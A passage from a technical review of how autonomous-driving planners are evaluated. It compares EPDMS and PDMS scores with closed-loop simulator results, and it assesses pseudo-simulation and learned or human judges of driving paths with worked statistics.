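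Its most useful addition here is extended comfort. A planner fails this test if, for example, the simulated accelerations from two successive plans differ by more than 0.7 m/s² (root mean square) where the plans overlap. Fu and colleagues found that the share of scenes in which ReCogDrive-2B passed fell from 86% to 28% after reinforcement learning. Qwen-Drive's share fell from 64% to 20%, and NoRD's only from 82% to 80%. Such planners generate each path from random noise, but the noise was not the main cause of the drop, since using the same noise for every plan raised a similar planner's result by only 0.2 percentage points.

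Leaving out the extended-comfort check can change the conclusion. Zhu and colleagues found that ReCogDrive-2B's EPDMS rose from 0.834 to 0.854, but they rescored single plans, which can't have an extended-comfort score. With the check included, Fu and colleagues found a fall from 0.864 to 0.813. Extended comfort has 2/16 of the weight, so a fall of 59 percentage points in it lowers EPDMS by about 0.07, roughly the difference between the two reported changes.

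On NAVSIM's harder test, reinforcement learning made no clear difference to the overall EPDMS of ReCogDrive or Qwen-Drive. After it, both planners stayed on the road more often but failed extended comfort far more often. NoRD improved from 0.178 to 0.257.

These planners were not trained on EPDMS, so the results show that it can detect some of the losses, but not whether training on it would prevent them. Adding a behaviour to the training target does seem to improve it. In the earlier test of ZTRS, extended comfort was much higher when the reward penalised conflicts between successive plans.

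Another repair is to include the effects of execution in training. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), which adapts released planners to real vehicles, compared rewarding the planned trajectory alone with a method that also updates the car's state after it executes the plan. The original planner had a closed-loop success rate of 82.2%. Training with the trajectory reward alone lowered the rate to 62.6%, while the method that included execution raised it to 84.8%. Adding imitation of driving in the target setting to that method raised the rate to 95.2%.

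## Whether the scores predict driving in a simulator that reacts

Developers often use a driving score to compare planners because running each one in a closed-loop simulator takes hours. This works only if planners that score well on logged scenes also drive well when their own actions change the scene.

### Displacement error and closed-loop driving

Distance from the recorded trajectory has long been considered a poor predictor of driving in a simulator that reacts. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten et al., 2023) found no meaningful relationship between displacement errors and closed-loop driving quality. In the 2023 nuPlan competition, the planner with the best open-loop result drove poorly in closed loop.

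A planner can also score well on displacement error without sensing its surroundings. On the nuScenes dataset, a small network matched the best planners of its time using only the car's own speed and acceleration. About 75% of nuScenes scenes are trivial straight driving, according to *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), so continuing at the same speed is usually a good guess. It is harder to score well on PDMS this way. *Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a score of 65.6 on NAVSIM for a network of this kind, against 83.4 for UniAD, an older camera-based planner.

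In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues at Bosch (2026) tested both kinds of measure on newer planners. They compared published results with driving scores on Bench2Drive, the set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each violation. A car that finishes the route but hits another vehicle (0.6) and runs a red light (0.7) scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 42.

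They used Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, which compares the order of the planners on two measures and ignores the size of the gaps. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For n planners without ties:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a planner's two ranks.

Wang and colleagues report a ρ of −0.36 between displacement error and driving score across seven planners, with a p-value of 0.43. Unrelated measures would produce a correlation at least this strong 43% of the time. The seven pairs in their table actually give a weaker ρ of −0.14. A useful error measure would correlate negatively with driving score, because smaller errors are better. But the correlation here is negative only because of TCP, which had by far the largest error and the lowest driving score. Among the other six planners,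 ρ is +0.37, so those with larger errors tended to drive slightly better.

### PDMS across eight planners

PDMS did much better. Wang and colleagues found eight planners with complete results on both benchmarks.

| Planner | Collision check (NC) | Progress (EP) | PDMS | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 91.3 | 93.5 (1st) | 83.02 (2nd) |
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 92.0 (2nd) | 89.15 (1st) |
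| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 84.3 | 91.6 (3rd) | 66.77 (5th) |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 89.3 (4th) | 76.15 (3rd) |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 81.8 | 88.6 (5th) | 73.86 (4th) |
| WoTE | 98.5 | 81.9 | 88.3 (6th) | 61.71 (6th) |
| Hydra-MDP | 98.3 | 78.7 | 86.5 (7th) | 59.95 (7th) |
| UniAD | 97.8 | 78.8 | 83.4 (8th) | 45.81 (8th) |

SafeDrive's two ranks differ by two places, four other planners' ranks differ by one, and the rest have the same rank both times. The squared differences add up to 8, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 48/504, or 0.90, with a p-value of 0.002.

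Of the individual checks, progress had the highest correlation with the driving score, at 0.83. Staying on the drivable area came next at 0.71, then time to collision at 0.59, and the collision check had the lowest, at 0.45.

Collisions may matter more than the low figure suggests, because a check can't separate planners that nearly all pass it. Apart from SafeDrive, the eight planners' collision results lie between 97.8 and 98.6, a difference of about a hundred scenes in NAVSIM's test set of 12,146, so their order on this check is partly luck. Their progress results, by contrast, span more than 12 points. Leaving out SafeDrive also raises the correlation from 0.45 to 0.67.

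Wang and colleagues show that two simpler formulas, NC × DAC × EP and DAC + EP, predict the planners' order exactly as well as PDMS, even though the second has no collision check. They treat this as a reason to prefer simpler formulas, but eight planners may be too few to tell one formula from another.

### SafeDrive's lower rank in closed loop

SafeDrive had the best result on every safety check but came fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution. They say a car that avoids every close approach gets a high PDMS, but on Bench2Drive it gets penalties for driving too slowly, each of which multiplies its score by 0.7.

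Wang and colleagues' own data fit this explanation badly. They report using a version of the driving score that reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit, so most of those penalties shouldn't apply. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, yet both beat it in closed loop. It could still drive too cautiously in traffic that reacts to it, which NAVSIM's progress check wouldn't measure. A count of why its routes failed would settle the matter, but the paper doesn't include one.

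### Adding planners to the comparison

The eight planners don't include DriveDPO, the planner trained on preference pairs, because the paper's table lists its driving score (62.02) but not its PDMS. Adding DriveDPO with its published PDMS of 90.0 lowers the correlation. Adding iPad (PDMS 91.7, driving score 65.02) and RFWorld (PDMS 90.5, driving score 62.38), which also have results on both benchmarks, lowers it further. *Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* introduced RFWorld.

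| Planners | ρ between PDMS and driving score |
|---|---|
| The original eight | 0.90 |
| With DriveDPO | 0.85 |
| With DriveDPO, iPad and RFWorld | 0.76 |
| The same eleven without UniAD, Hydra-MDP and WoTE | 0.38 |

The last row matters most for anyone choosing between current planners. UniAD, Hydra-MDP and WoTE come last on both measures, and much of the overall correlation comes from the gap between them and the rest. Among the eight planners with a PDMS above 88.5, the order on NAVSIM is a poor predictor of the order on Bench2Drive, and a ρ of 0.38 could easily arise by chance. Preference training usually adds one or two points of PDMS, which is within the range of these eight planners' scores.

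The correlation also depends on the choice of published figures. Wang and colleagues took VADv2's PDMS of 89.3 from its own paper, while the comparison by Guo and colleagues lists a version of VADv2 at 80.9. With 80.9, ρ for the original eight would be 0.60. The 89.3 figure is probably the better match because the driving score comes from the same paper.

Closed-loop results are noisy too. According to Wang and colleagues, a model's driving score varies by about 5 points between runs with different random seeds, and most papers report one run. The scores of WoTE, DriveDPO, RFWorld, iPad and SafeDrive are within 5.1 points of each other, so a second run could put them in a different order.

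The planners also differ in their image networks, sensors and training data, any of which could improve both results. Developers usually train one copy of a planner on NAVSIM's real recordings and another on driving from CARLA, so the two results come from different trained networks. The correlation therefore shows that a design that works well on one benchmark tends to work well on the other, which is weaker than showing that a particular model's PDMS predicts how that model will drive.

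### Comparisons within a single model

Comparing versions of one model removes most of these differences. Guo and colleagues tested 20 checkpoints of iPad, saved at different points in training, in both open and closed loop on Bench2Drive. Their open-loop score uses the PDMS formula, with some changes to the checks.

The total score and progress correlated positively with closed-loop driving performance. The collision and time-to-collision checks correlated negatively, so checkpoints that seemed safer in open loop tended to drive worse in closed loop. Comfort also correlated negatively, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the many hazards in Bench2Drive that require abrupt braking. They also report a negative correlation for displacement error, so checkpoints closer to the recorded driving tended to drive better.

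The negative result for collisions may not be real. Bench2Drive reserves only 50 clips for open-loop tests, and checkpoints of a model that has already converged probably differ by very few collisions. With 20 checkpoints, a correlation must be above about 0.44 or below about -0.44 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and Guo and colleagues don't discuss significance.

A much larger study at Waymo found closer agreement. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes, all with nearly the same design as MotionLM, on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. As training compute increased, the models' displacement errors and their failures in closed-loop simulation both fell.

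For the closed-loop test, the researchers briefly trained each model to follow a route and then had it drive 30-second scenes. Some of the other road users replayed their logged movements, while learned models controlled others, which could react. Ten times a second, the planner generated 128 possible paths, chose one close to their average, with a bonus for progress, and followed the start of it. The researchers adjusted this bonus for each model so that all drove about equally assertively. Otherwise, a larger model might have done better just by being more or less cautious.

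Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. However, they count a scene as a failure if the car causes a collision or makes much more or much less progress than the human driver. So two of the three kinds of failure are departures from human driving, which the models learned to imitate. The paper doesn't report collisions separately, so it's unclear how much of the improvement was in safety.

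Baniodeh and colleagues tested only one design, although Wang and colleagues cite their study as showing that the relationship does not hold across different designs. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found no relationship because they compared models that differed in many ways. The models in their study differed mainly in scale. A larger model trained on more data probably improves at many things together, but a model trained to raise one score may not.

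### The effect of traffic that doesn't react

Both Wang and colleagues and Guo and colleagues partly attribute the disagreements between open-loop and closed-loop results to replayed traffic. If a planner cuts in just ahead of a car whose recorded driver happened to be slowing down, the replay shows no collision, although the same manoeuvre in another scene would force someone to brake hard. A planner that always waits for a large gap also does well in a four-second replay, but in dense traffic it may never find one.

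Tests that change only the traffic suggest a smaller effect. *NAVSIM* compared PDMS with closed-loop scores on nuPlan, first with other cars replaying their recorded paths and then with cars following simple reactive rules. The correlation hardly changed. Shortening the simulation from 15 seconds to 4, the length of a NAVSIM plan, raised the correlation.

*Driving on Memory* (2026) also found a large gap without reactive traffic. On 14 NAVSIM scenes in a simulator with replayed traffic, it compared the planner DrivoR with two planners that receive no camera images. DrivoR's lead grew substantially when the planners had to plan repeatedly, although the scenes were just as short. In open loop, every planner starts from the car's recorded motion, which is a strong hint about what to do next. In closed loop, only the first plan starts this way, and later ones start from wherever the planner has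 taken the car.

These results point to accumulated errors more than to the behaviour of other drivers. But the simple reactive cars on nuPlan may be too predictable to show the full effect, and 14 scenes is a very small sample.

### Training on a score

Even if planners' scores correlated perfectly with how well they drive in the simulator, that wouldn't show what happens when developers train a planner to raise its score, as the earlier example of the undetected crash illustrates.

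In *DriveReward*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) directly tested how the choice of training reward affects driving. They trained an eight-billion-parameter vision-language model to imitate the driving in Bench2Drive's training data. They then continued training it with reinforcement learning under different rewards and ran each version on the 220 routes.

| Training | Driving score | Routes completed without violations | Smooth driving |
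|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9% |
| PDMS, as predicted by a smaller model | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| PDMS, computed by rules | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8% |
| PDMS by rules, plus following directions and traffic law | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4% |

Training on the rule-based score added nearly 15 points, about three times the usual variation between runs. This is good evidence that optimising PDMS can improve closed-loop driving, at least for a planner that starts out weak. The trained planner still scored about 10 points below iPad. Its average speed relative to nearby traffic barely changed, so it didn't gain simply by driving faster or slower.

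A prediction of PDMS produced three-quarters of the gain. The predictor was a one-billion-parameter model that Chen and colleagues had trained on nuPlan recordings and never on CARLA. The reward therefore doesn't have to be exact to help. The two extra rewards in the last row are for following the navigation command and for obeying red lights and solid lane markings. They added 2.1 points, which is within the normal variation between runs.

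Smoothness fell each time the driving score rose. Some of the drop may come from emergency braking that prevented crashes. But the comfort check in PDMS also did little to reward smoothness during training, as with the uneven plans in the previous section.

Other planners got worse in closed loop after open-loop training. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* gave AutoVLA, a vision-language planner, further training on a traffic conflict it often failed to pass safely. Open-loop training on logged moments cut the share of runs in which the car passed the conflict safely from 59.5% to 22.7%. Two rounds of closed-loop training raised it to 78.5%. In similar scenes without the conflict, the open-loop version made slightly more progress than before, but its share of runs without an incident fell from 98.2% to 91.4%.

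Gao and colleagues cite a broader comparison of 20 learned planners on 28 kinds of dangerous event, in which higher open-loop scores did not reliably mean better closed-loop performance. The best learned planner handled 62% of cases, compared with 81% for a planner with hand-written rules. Yang and colleagues recommend treating open-loop results as supplementary, not as final evidence of driving quality.

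A planner can't learn well from logged moments how to recover from its own mistakes. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, to full driving in simulation. Before closed-loop training, steering failures outnumbered front collisions by at least 2.5 to 1, so the training focused on examples of the car correcting its sideways position. Without those examples, the planner performed only slightly better than it had after offline training.

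In *World Engine* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues generated risky encounters from real scenes and further trained existing driving models on them. They report a 45.5% lower collision rate in an industrial closed-loop simulator.

### Pseudo-simulation

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* tries to measure recovery without a full simulation. Its method, which NAVSIM's harder test uses, has two stages. In the first, the planner makes a four-second plan from a real recorded moment, and a program simulates the drive and scores it with EPDMS. Other vehicles react by simple rules, while pedestrians repeat their recorded movements.

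The second stage starts from positions around the place the human driver reached after four seconds. They lie half a metre apart sideways, up to 2 metres on each side, and 5 metres apart along the road. A program creates camera images for each position in advance from a 3D reconstruction of the scene. The planner makes a new plan from each one, and starting positions near the end of its first plan count for more:

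weight = exp(−distance² / 0.2)

Suppose the first plan scores 0.95 and ends 0.1 metres from one starting position and 0.4 metres from another. If we ignore more distant positions, the nearer one gets 68% of the weight and the other gets 32%. If the planner scores 0.9 from the first position but 0 from the second because it leaves the road, its second-stage score is 0.68 × 0.9, or 0.61. The final score is the product of the two stages, 0.95 × 0.61, or 0.58, compared with 0.95 in a one-stage test.

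Across 83 planners on nuPlan, this score had a linear correlation of 0.89 with the results of eight-second closed-loop simulations, compared with 0.83 for a one-stage version of the same test. Displacement error had almost no correlation with the simulation results. The two-stage test needs about 13 plans per scene, while the closed-loop simulation needs 80, and the two-stage plans can all run in parallel because the images are made in advance.

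Image quality seems to be a minor problem. The planner LTF scored 62.3 on the real images from the first stage and 61.0 on synthetic versions of the same views. Its score fell to 44.2 when it started from the shifted positions, so the new positions caused most of the drop.

The correlation of 0.89 probably overstates the test's value for current planners. The 83 planners are mostly variants of a few basic designs. Some simply continue at a constant speed, and a test can easily rank these below a competent planner. The 83 planners also received exact maps and positions instead of camera images. The researchers chose the weighting and the multiplication partly because these gave high correlations on the same planners. They left out traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort, which nuPlan's closed-loop test doesn't support.

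The later paper *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) provides a small independent check. It tests five versions of DrivoR, a camera-based planner, on NAVSIM's harder test and in the closed-loop simulator HUGSIM. Two versions learned by self-play, in which copies of the planner control all the vehicles in a simplified simulation. Another trained on extra recovery examples from SimScale, a dataset whose creators selected paths for their high EPDMS.

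| Version of DrivoR | EPDMS | HUGSIM driving score |
|---|---|---|
| One plan, imitation | 25.5 | 20.7 |
| One plan, self-play | 29.5 | 33.2 |
| 64 proposals, imitation | 48.3 | 35.7 |
| 64 proposals, self-play | 50.1 | 38.5 |
| 64 proposals, imitation and SimScale | 54.7 | 38.1 |

The planners rank in almost the same order on EPDMS and the closed-loop score (ρ = 0.90), but the gaps between them are very different. Among the versions with 64 proposals, adding the SimScale examples raised EPDMS by 6.4 points and the closed-loop score by 2.4. Self-play, which wasn't aimed at EPDMS, raised EPDMS by 1.8 and the closed-loop score by 2.8. Training data that favour a high EPDMS can therefore raise that score much more than the closed-loop score.

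The HUGSIM score also has faults. In its hardest scenes, where other cars try to cause a crash, the imitation version with 64 proposals scored 32.5 and the self-play version 21.6. Rowe and colleagues found that the imitation version tended to drive fast and so sometimes outran the attacking cars, while the self-play version gave way and often got stuck. Across all scenes, the imitation version collided at an average of 5.27 metres per second, compared with 1.95 for the self-play version.

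## Whether automatic rankings agree with human judgement

Experienced drivers regularly lose points under rule-based scores. According to *DriveCritic* (October 2025), the recorded drivers in NAVSIM's standard test set average 0.87 for lane keeping, as low as their progress score. They often leave the lane centre for good reason, but a program that ranks plans by EPDMS would mark them down for it and might prefer a plan that most people would consider worse.

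### Pairs chosen where EPDMS is weak

*DriveCritic* collects 5,730 pairs of paths from scenes of this kind and tests how often various judges choose the path a person chose. One path in each pair is the recorded drive, and the other comes from a fixed list. The test set has 1,166 pairs. In 663 (the lane pairs), the path that makes more progress strays from the lane centre, while the other keeps to its lane. In the remaining 503 (the progress pairs), the recorded drive is slow, the alternative gets further, and both pass every other check.

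The paper's lead author labelled the whole test set, with the two paths in each pair shown in random order, and discarded pairs too ambiguous to judge. The author preferred the recorded drive in 608 lane pairs (92%) and 304 progress pairs (60%). Nobody else labelled the pairs, so agreement with other people was not measured.

EPDMS agreed with only 41.4% of the labels, which is worse than chance, partly because the pairs came from scenes selected for its likely mistakes. The paths in a progress pair differ only in progress, so EPDMS always ranks the faster one first and can be right in only 199 of the 503 pairs. In a lane pair, failing the lane-keeping check lowers the score as much as losing 0.4 in progress, so a slow path that stays in its lane often ranks first. EPDMS would probably agree with people more often in ordinary traffic.

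The test also seems to use EPDMS without its human filter, since the recorded drivers lose points for lane keeping. The filter would give both paths full marks for lane keeping wherever the recorded driver failed that check. EPDMS would then score the recorded drive higher in those pairs, because it makes more progress, so its ranking would usually match the label.

### A model as the judge

*DriveCritic* also trains a vision-language model with seven billion parameters to choose between the paths. The model receives camera images, a map showing each path, the car's speed and acceleration, and the two subscores for lane keeping and progress. It matched 76.0% of the labels, compared with 55.2% for GPT-5 without extra training.

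However, always choosing the recorded drive would match 78.2%. The model doesn't know which path was recorded, so this is not a fair test of its judgement. But a program that labels training data does have the recording, and in these scenes it could match the human labels slightly better by ignoring the model. (This works only when one candidate is the recorded drive itself, which is rarely true of the candidates a planner generates.)

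The model's training labels were generated automatically. *DriveCritic* assumes that the recorded drive is better in every lane pair, and uses GPT-5 to label the progress pairs with instructions based on the human labeller's guidelines. GPT-5 reached 82% accuracy with those instructions. If it is equally accurate on the progress pairs, this labelling procedure would match about 88% of the test labels, well above the share matched by the model trained on its output.

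### What happened when ambiguous pairs were removed

In *DriveJudge* (June 2026), Sun, Xie and colleagues reused these pairs to test another judge. They say GPT-4 labelled the test pairs and people verified the labels, which conflicts with *DriveCritic*'s account. They also removed pairs they considered ambiguous, such as a choice between creeping forward and standing still, which left 862 pairs.

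| Judge | Agreement on 1,166 pairs | Agreement on 862 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 41.4% | 56.5% |
| Always the recorded drive | 78.2% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5, no extra training | 55.2% | 55.2% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| DriveJudge, 8 billion parameters | – | 82.8% |

(The second row is calculated from the label counts for the full set. For the smaller set it is the paper's result for displacement error, which always picks the recorded drive because that drive's error is zero. GPT-5's two figures are identical, so the second may simply repeat the first.)

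The labels favoured the recorded drive in 912 of the original 1,166 pairs. The 70.5% agreement on the remaining 862 pairs means that they favoured it in 608 of those, so they must have favoured it in all 304 removed pairs. If the removed pairs were ambiguous, one would expect some of their labels to have favoured the other candidate.

The number 304 is also the number of progress pairs in which the labeller preferred the slower, recorded drive. If those were the pairs removed, the faster path is the right answer in every remaining progress pair. EPDMS would have got all the removed pairs wrong, and leaving them out would raise its agreement to 56.0%, close to the reported 56.5%. A simple rule could then match 94% of the labels by choosing the faster path in progress pairs and the recorded drive in lane pairs. DriveJudge's 82.8% would still be an improvement over EPDMS on the same pairs, but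 the test would no longer include progress pairs in which the labeller preferred the slower drive.

Leaving out cases on which human annotators disagree can make any judge look more accurate. Sun, Zheng and colleagues studied 151 difficult scenes and trained a model to detect whether a plan adds a danger that the recorded drive avoided. Its accuracy rose from 72% to 100% when they excluded cases on which their three annotators disagreed. The higher figure shows that the model can learn the clear cases, but a planner also has to act in the unclear ones.

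### Deciding which rules apply

DriveJudge doesn't score a path directly. A vision-language model looks at the scene and decides which of seven rules are relevant, and a program then computes the score from those rules:

score = Π (1 − g + g·s) × Σ g·w·s / Σ g·w

Here, s is a rule's result, w is its weight, and g is 1 if the model classifies the rule as relevant and 0 otherwise. The product covers the collision, road-edge and direction checks, and the sums cover the other four.

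Suppose roadworks block a lane and the car briefly uses the opposite one, so the direction and lane-keeping checks both give 0 and every other check gives 1. The score is 0 with all the rules switched on, but 1 if the model switches off those two. The paper shows a real scene of this kind, which EPDMS penalised heavily and DriveJudge scored at 1.00.

The rules can't simply ignore driving in the opposite lane, because whether human annotators accepted it depended on why the car was there and for how long. The annotators accepted a driver crossing a double yellow line to get past a stopped truck, but rejected one who stayed in the opposite lane too long and another who cut through it on a left turn.

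To teach the model when to disregard a rule, Sun, Xie and colleagues collected 33,577 two-second windows from drives with low rule-based scores. Annotators judged the driving reasonable in 84.7% of them, so most of these low scores were false alarms. When an annotator approved of driving that a rule had scored low, the model learned to switch that rule off. The same procedure applies to the collision check. The model is instructed that collisions always matter, but the formula still allows it to switch the check off.

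On 1,083 test windows, DriveJudge scored a randomly chosen reasonable drive above a randomly chosen unreasonable one 78.9% of the time, compared with 57.7% for EPDMS and 50% for chance. Accuracy would be misleading here, because calling every drive reasonable is right 76.7% of the time. GPT-5.4 reached that accuracy at one cut-off but did no better than chance at scoring reasonable drives above unreasonable ones.

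This training helped much less with choosing between two paths. After it, a two-billion-parameter DriveJudge matched 58.8% of the pair labels, barely more than EPDMS. Reinforcement learning on *DriveCritic*'s training pairs then raised this to 80.6%. Much of DriveJudge's agreement on pairs may therefore come from learning how *DriveCritic* labels them, including the assumption that the recorded drive is better in lane pairs.

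Context also matters less when developers compare whole planners. Sun, Xie and colleagues scored eight planners with both measures, and the rankings differed only in the order of the third and fourth planners. A score can be wrong about many individual scenes and still rank planners sensibly on average. Preference training uses the rankings from individual scenes, so those errors affect it more.

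### Rules with explicit priorities

Other rules may agree with people better than EPDMS does. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) formalises 19 driving objectives and ranks them by priority, so a car may leave its lane to avoid hitting someone. A violation's weight is 2<sup>m</sup>, where m is the number of objectives with lower priority. In a simple example, a collision has a weight of 8 and the other three violations have weights of 4, 1 and 1, so a collision counts for more than the other three combined.

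On a public dataset of human preferences covering 92 scenarios, the rule-based ranking disagreed with people on about 20% of pairs. Individual annotators typically matched the overall preference about 84% of the time, so the rules came fairly close to the agreement expected of another person. This result isn't directly comparable with EPDMS's 41.4%, because *DriveCritic* deliberately selected difficult pairs. It suggests that a written rule can capture much of what people want if its priorities fit the situation.

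### Waymo's rater feedback score

People can also rate paths in advance, so that a program can score new plans against their ratings. Xu and colleagues do this in the Waymo dataset of rare events described earlier, which has three rated paths per scene. A model generates up to 64 paths, a program selects about a dozen varied ones, and raters choose three of those, at least one of which must show good driving.

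Each path starts with 10 points. Raters subtract 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They may subtract more when several faults occur together. A path whose only fault is a near miss therefore gets 8, the same as one that brakes unnecessarily and is inefficient.

A plan receives a path's full rating inside a box around that path and a shrinking share outside it. The limit is the distance from the path to the edge of the box. An error of twice the limit leaves a tenth of the rating, and three times the limit leaves a hundredth. Suppose a plan at normal road speed runs 1.5 metres to the side of a path rated 10. After three seconds the limit is 1 metre, so the plan gets 10 × 0.1<sup>0.5</sup>, or 3.2. After five seconds the limit is 1.8 metres, so it gets the full 10. The rater feedback score (RFS) is the average of the two,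 6.6.

The minimum score is 4, so a plan that copies a path rated 2 gets the same score as one that follows a path the raters never considered, even if that path is safe.

The ratings agreed well with results from a simulator where other road users react. In a supplement to the dataset paper, Xu and colleagues had the car follow the rated paths and measured collisions, road departures and progress. The top-rated path also performed best in simulation 82% of the time, compared with 51% for the path with the lowest displacement error. This supports the raters' judgement of the paths they saw, but doesn't test how well the boxes extend that judgement to new plans.

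### Displacement error as a substitute for ratings

Waymo ranks entries in its public challenge by Rater Feedback Score (RFS) and also reports their average displacement error from the highest-rated path. Across 19 entries, Xu and colleagues found only a mild relationship between the two, so even distance from the path people liked best is a weak substitute for their ratings. WayNet had one of the lowest errors, at 2.8 metres, but a much lower RFS than most entries. HMVLM had a larger error than many but one of the best scores.

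RFS also has weaknesses. Sun, Zheng and colleagues found that 40% of the plans in the highest RFS group added a danger that wasn't in the recorded drive, and that RFS tracked these dangers less well than displacement error did. In one scene, the recorded driver gave way to a cyclist, but a plan that didn't give way got a perfect 10 because raters had given their top rating to a path that didn't either. In another, a plan heading for the edge of the road on a sharp turn got a 10 because it fell within the box around the top-rated path, even though that path stayed on the road.

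The disagreement is partly about what counts as danger. Sun, Zheng and colleagues asked annotators to flag any plausible added risk, including future risk, and treated the recorded drive as the standard. Waymo's raters could approve of a path riskier than the recorded driver's. The three project researchers who labelled the 151 scenes agreed on 79% of them. Two annotators from outside the project were less consistent. They had less training and found it hard to picture the car's motion from a path drawn on an image.

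### Rankings from a vision-language model

*VL-DPO* (May 2026), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Waymo, uses the vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to pick one of a planner's 12 paths. The model receives recent camera images and an overhead view of the paths, and analyzes the road layout, nearby objects and likely hazards before choosing.

The paths chosen by the vision-language model had an average RFS of 7.30, only slightly better than the 7.23 for the paths the planner considered most likely. Choosing the most central of the 12 paths scored 7.29, so by this measure the model was almost no better than this simple geometric rule. Its choices did have a lower ADE than the planner's most likely paths, at 2.95 metres compared with 3.19.

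The researchers then trained the planner in several ways. Imitation here means copying the path that human raters scored highest.

| Training | RFS | ADE |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| Model's preferences only | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitation only | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation and human preferences | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation and the model's preferences | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

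Used alone, the model's preferences raised RFS by 0.15 but moved the planner further from the path that people liked best. This may be because DPO only trains the planner to separate the chosen path from the rejected ones, not to stay near a good example. Adding imitation, which supplies that example, gave the best RFS, so the best version still depends on human ratings.

The comparison with human preferences is closer than RFS alone suggests. The model's preferences gave an RFS 0.15 higher than human preferences did, but human preferences gave an ADE 0.21 metres lower. RFS is the same wherever a plan lies inside the box, so a planner can get closer to the preferred path without its score rising. The paper reports no repeated runs, and the evaluation set has only 479 scenes.

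### Eleven comparisons against three

*VL-DPO* attributes the higher RFS to having more comparisons. Three rated paths give three pairs per scene, while the model's choice gives eleven. The paper describes the larger set as a richer account of what not to do, and adds that human labels can be noisy.

The explanation is plausible but gives the eleven comparisons too much weight. They all come from one decision and share the same winner, so if the model picks badly, all eleven favour the wrong path. They also don't rank the rejected paths against each other. Choosing one path out of twelve has 12 possible results, and ranking three has 6, so the model's labels contain more information, but far less than four times as much.

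The vision-language model compares paths that the planner generated, while the human raters compared paths from another model, which may include some the planner would hardly ever produce. Training on the planner's own paths may correct mistakes the planner is likely to make. Similarly, Tian and Goel's simulator learned more from pairs of its own simulations than from pairs that included recordings.

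A fairer test would use only three of the eleven pairs, or ask people to choose among the same twelve paths. Another control would mark the most central path as preferred, since it scored almost as well as the model's choice. Without these tests, the results don't show that a vision-language model ranks driving better than people do.

### Choosing between rules, models and people

Rules are the least expensive way to rank plans for a large training set, and they produce the same ranking every time. When a rule ranks a plan badly, a developer can find the check that caused it and change it. But a rule can only use what the program has labelled. Xu and colleagues point out that PDMS requires the positions and future movements of everything the car might hit, which are impractical to supply for something like a flock of birds.

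A vision-language model can recognise birds in an image, but its errors are harder to trace. DriveCritic changed its answer in 18% of pairs when the two paths swapped places. In one case it stated that no vehicle was blocking the road when one was, and chose the wrong path. DriveJudge is easier to check because it lists the rules it used, although a developer still can't be sure why it left a rule out.

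Human raters can weigh courtesy and caution without anyone having to define them. But they judge how a path looks against a recording and never find out whether it would have ended in a crash. Waymo's raters can see what other road users did next in the log, but not how those users would have reacted to a different path.

These strengths suggest using rules to check collisions and road edges, which need precise measurement, and people or models to decide when a lane departure or slow progress is justified. A few human comparisons might also be enough to correct the balance between lane keeping and progress in EPDMS, through the reward-repair method described earlier. Developers would need to retest any judge after training a planner on its rankings. Sun, Xie and colleagues have not yet trained a planner on DriveJudge's scores, so nobody knows whether a planner would learn to drive better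 or to produce scenes in which the model switches off rules that would penalise the planner.

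## From proxy rankings to crashes on real roads

A ranking of candidate futures, whether from a rule or a human rater, is made without observing what would have happened on the road. It can reduce real crashes only through a series of steps, and researchers have tested some of these steps much better than others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Ranking candidates leads to fewer predicted collisions | Measured, although QCNet improved about as much without the collision rule |
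| Fewer predicted collisions lead to better plans | Not measured by Azevedo and colleagues, who connected no predictor to a planner |
| Higher-scoring plans lead to better driving in simulation | Measured, with mixed results |
| Better driving in simulation leads to fewer real crashes | No crash data for any of the ranking methods described so far |

A planner trained on rankings of its own paths skips the first two steps but still depends on the others. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists the mismatch between offline proxy measures and online performance among the field's core training problems.

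Good evidence for each step wouldn't automatically be good evidence for the whole chain. In the test of 83 planners described earlier, the two-stage score had a linear correlation of 0.89 with closed-loop results. Suppose those results in turn had a correlation of 0.5 with safety on real roads, which is a made-up figure. With r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> for the two correlations, the correlation between the score and real safety must lie in this range:

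r<sub>1</sub>r<sub>2</sub> ± √((1 − r<sub>1</sub>²)(1 − r<sub>2</sub>²))

Here that means anywhere from 0.05 to 0.84. Only a direct comparison with real driving could narrow it down.

### Predicted collisions and real crashes

A collision between two predicted paths is a forecasting error, and its effect on safety depends on how the planner uses the forecast. If the two cars are far away, the error may have no effect.

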